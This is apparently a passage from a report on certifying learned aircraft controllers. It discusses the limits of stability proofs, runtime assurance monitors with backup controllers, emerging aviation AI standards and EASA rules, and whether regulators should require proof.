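The proof establishes that airspeed, angle of attack, pitch rate and pitch angle return to their values in level flight. Altitude is not among these four states, so the aircraft could hit the ground before it recovers. To rule this out, the engineer would have to add altitude to the model and prove, with a barrier function, that the aircraft stays above a minimum height. Guaranteeing a limit on recovery time would also require proving how fast V decreases.

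**Operating states.** The model describes only motion in the vertical plane, so it does not cover an aircraft that is rolling or turning. Other speeds need separate proofs.

The proof assumes no wind or sensor error. It also relies on polynomials fitted to NASA's aerodynamic data. These fit the data very closely between −5 and 15 degrees of angle of attack, but miss important features of the lift and pitching moment between 15 and 40 degrees. To stay within the accurate range, an ellipsoid centered on the level-flight angle of about 2.8 degrees can have a half-width of at most 7.8 degrees. Shrinking the original ellipsoid to that width without changing its shape leaves about 1/500 of its volume. The smaller ellipsoid would no longer cover a gust that raises the angle of attack to 30 degrees.

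The engineer could recover some of this volume by proving that V decreases for every model within a stated distance of NASA's data. The switching delay reduces the region further. If the nose is rising at 20 degrees per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds can add about 2 degrees to the angle of attack, a quarter of the remaining half-width.

The evidence for the backup would be a proof for the polynomial model, simulations with NASA's full data, and flight tests that start near the edge of the region. The learned controller would need enough testing to show that it rarely needs the backup.

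A strong gust could carry the aircraft out of the region before the monitor can act, and neither controller would then have a guarantee. The pilot on the ground could take over, or a separate controller could attempt a stall recovery. The engineer should test this last resort too, because the aircraft will need it in the conditions that the model describes least accurately.

### What aviation rules ask for

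Designers of commercial aircraft already have to show that an aircraft remains safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, as Hobbs and colleagues explain. This requirement does not prescribe a method. Around 2010, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, the evidence for flight control laws typically included no nonlinear proof.

Learned controllers fit poorly into existing software standards such as DO-178C. These standards suit software in which engineers turn each requirement into lines of code, but a trained network has no particular line that implements a given requirement. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on this problem since 2019. Its draft standard for machine learning is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments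 on the draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gave the end of 2026.

According to its title, the draft is a process standard, so it covers how a company develops a product and gets it approved. A stability proof could be part of the evidence for approval.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A network that moves the elevator many times a second without human involvement fits neither description well. EASA planned a second proposal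 for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still described the first document as a proposal.

EASA's framework has four parts: an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the AI itself, human factors, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. Developers must also define the operating conditions the system is designed for. Together, these requirements amount to a safety argument based on several kinds of evidence. A certified inner region would help define the operating conditions, and runtime assurance would help reduce the remaining risk.

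ASTM International has published a standard, F3269, for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues see it as a near-term route to approval for controllers that engineers cannot verify by current methods. With runtime assurance, most of the verification work concerns the monitor, the switching logic and the backup.

### Should regulators require proof?

Proof has an advantage over testing when failures must be very rare. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a company would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Simulation is faster, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents rare conditions.

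*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) computes limits on the networks' outputs, then works out every way an encounter between two aircraft could end. The study proved some networks safe for aircraft whose motion stays within stated bounds, but found potentially unsafe encounters when it relaxed those bounds. The failed proofs showed which assumptions about the aircraft mattered.

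Song and colleagues argue that an authority can trust a finished controller given a proof that some forward-invariant set contains all permitted starting states and no unsafe ones. They expect authorities to be reluctant to approve a controller without such a proof.

Critics of a general requirement can point out that many good controllers would fail it. The twelve-state quadrotor of Li and colleagues, for example, recovered in every simulation but has no proof. As Samari and colleagues note, failing to find a certificate does not show whether a controller is safe. A strict rule might lead companies to choose simpler controllers that are easier to verify but handle gusts or damage less well. It could also give false comfort if the model is inaccurate.

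Current practice shows that aircraft can be very safe without nonlinear proofs, but linear analysis and random simulation can miss a dangerous motion, as the F/A-18 losses showed.

Redundancy helps only if the parts fail in different situations. Two copies of the same network give the same command in the same state, so they fail from the same starting states. A backup of a different design is more useful. How much it helps depends on how often the learned controller needs rescue and how often the rescue fails. If the controller needs rescue once in 1,000 flight hours, at most one rescue in a million may fail to meet the target of one failure in a billion hours. If 2% of rescues fail, as AFRL estimates for Auto GCAS, the controller may need rescue at most once in 20 million hours.

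This is why Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the learned controller. It does leave much less to prove, because the backup can be a simple control law with a few adjustable numbers, and the monitor only has to evaluate one function or run one short simulation. For machines that have such a backup, it seems reasonable to require proof that the backup and the monitor are correct, and testing for the learned controller.

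The remaining difficulty is defining success. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most filters protect the vehicle from collisions but do not check whether it can still complete its task. For example, a delivery robot that stops safely every few metres would satisfy its safety proof but be useless for making deliveries.

Some machines have no adequate backup controller. A walking robot cannot safely stop in mid-stride, and if only the network can keep it upright, the monitor has nothing to switch to. The evidence must then be about the network itself. If nobody can prove that the network is stable over a large enough region, the operator can still limit the damage from a fall, for example by keeping people out of the robot's reach.
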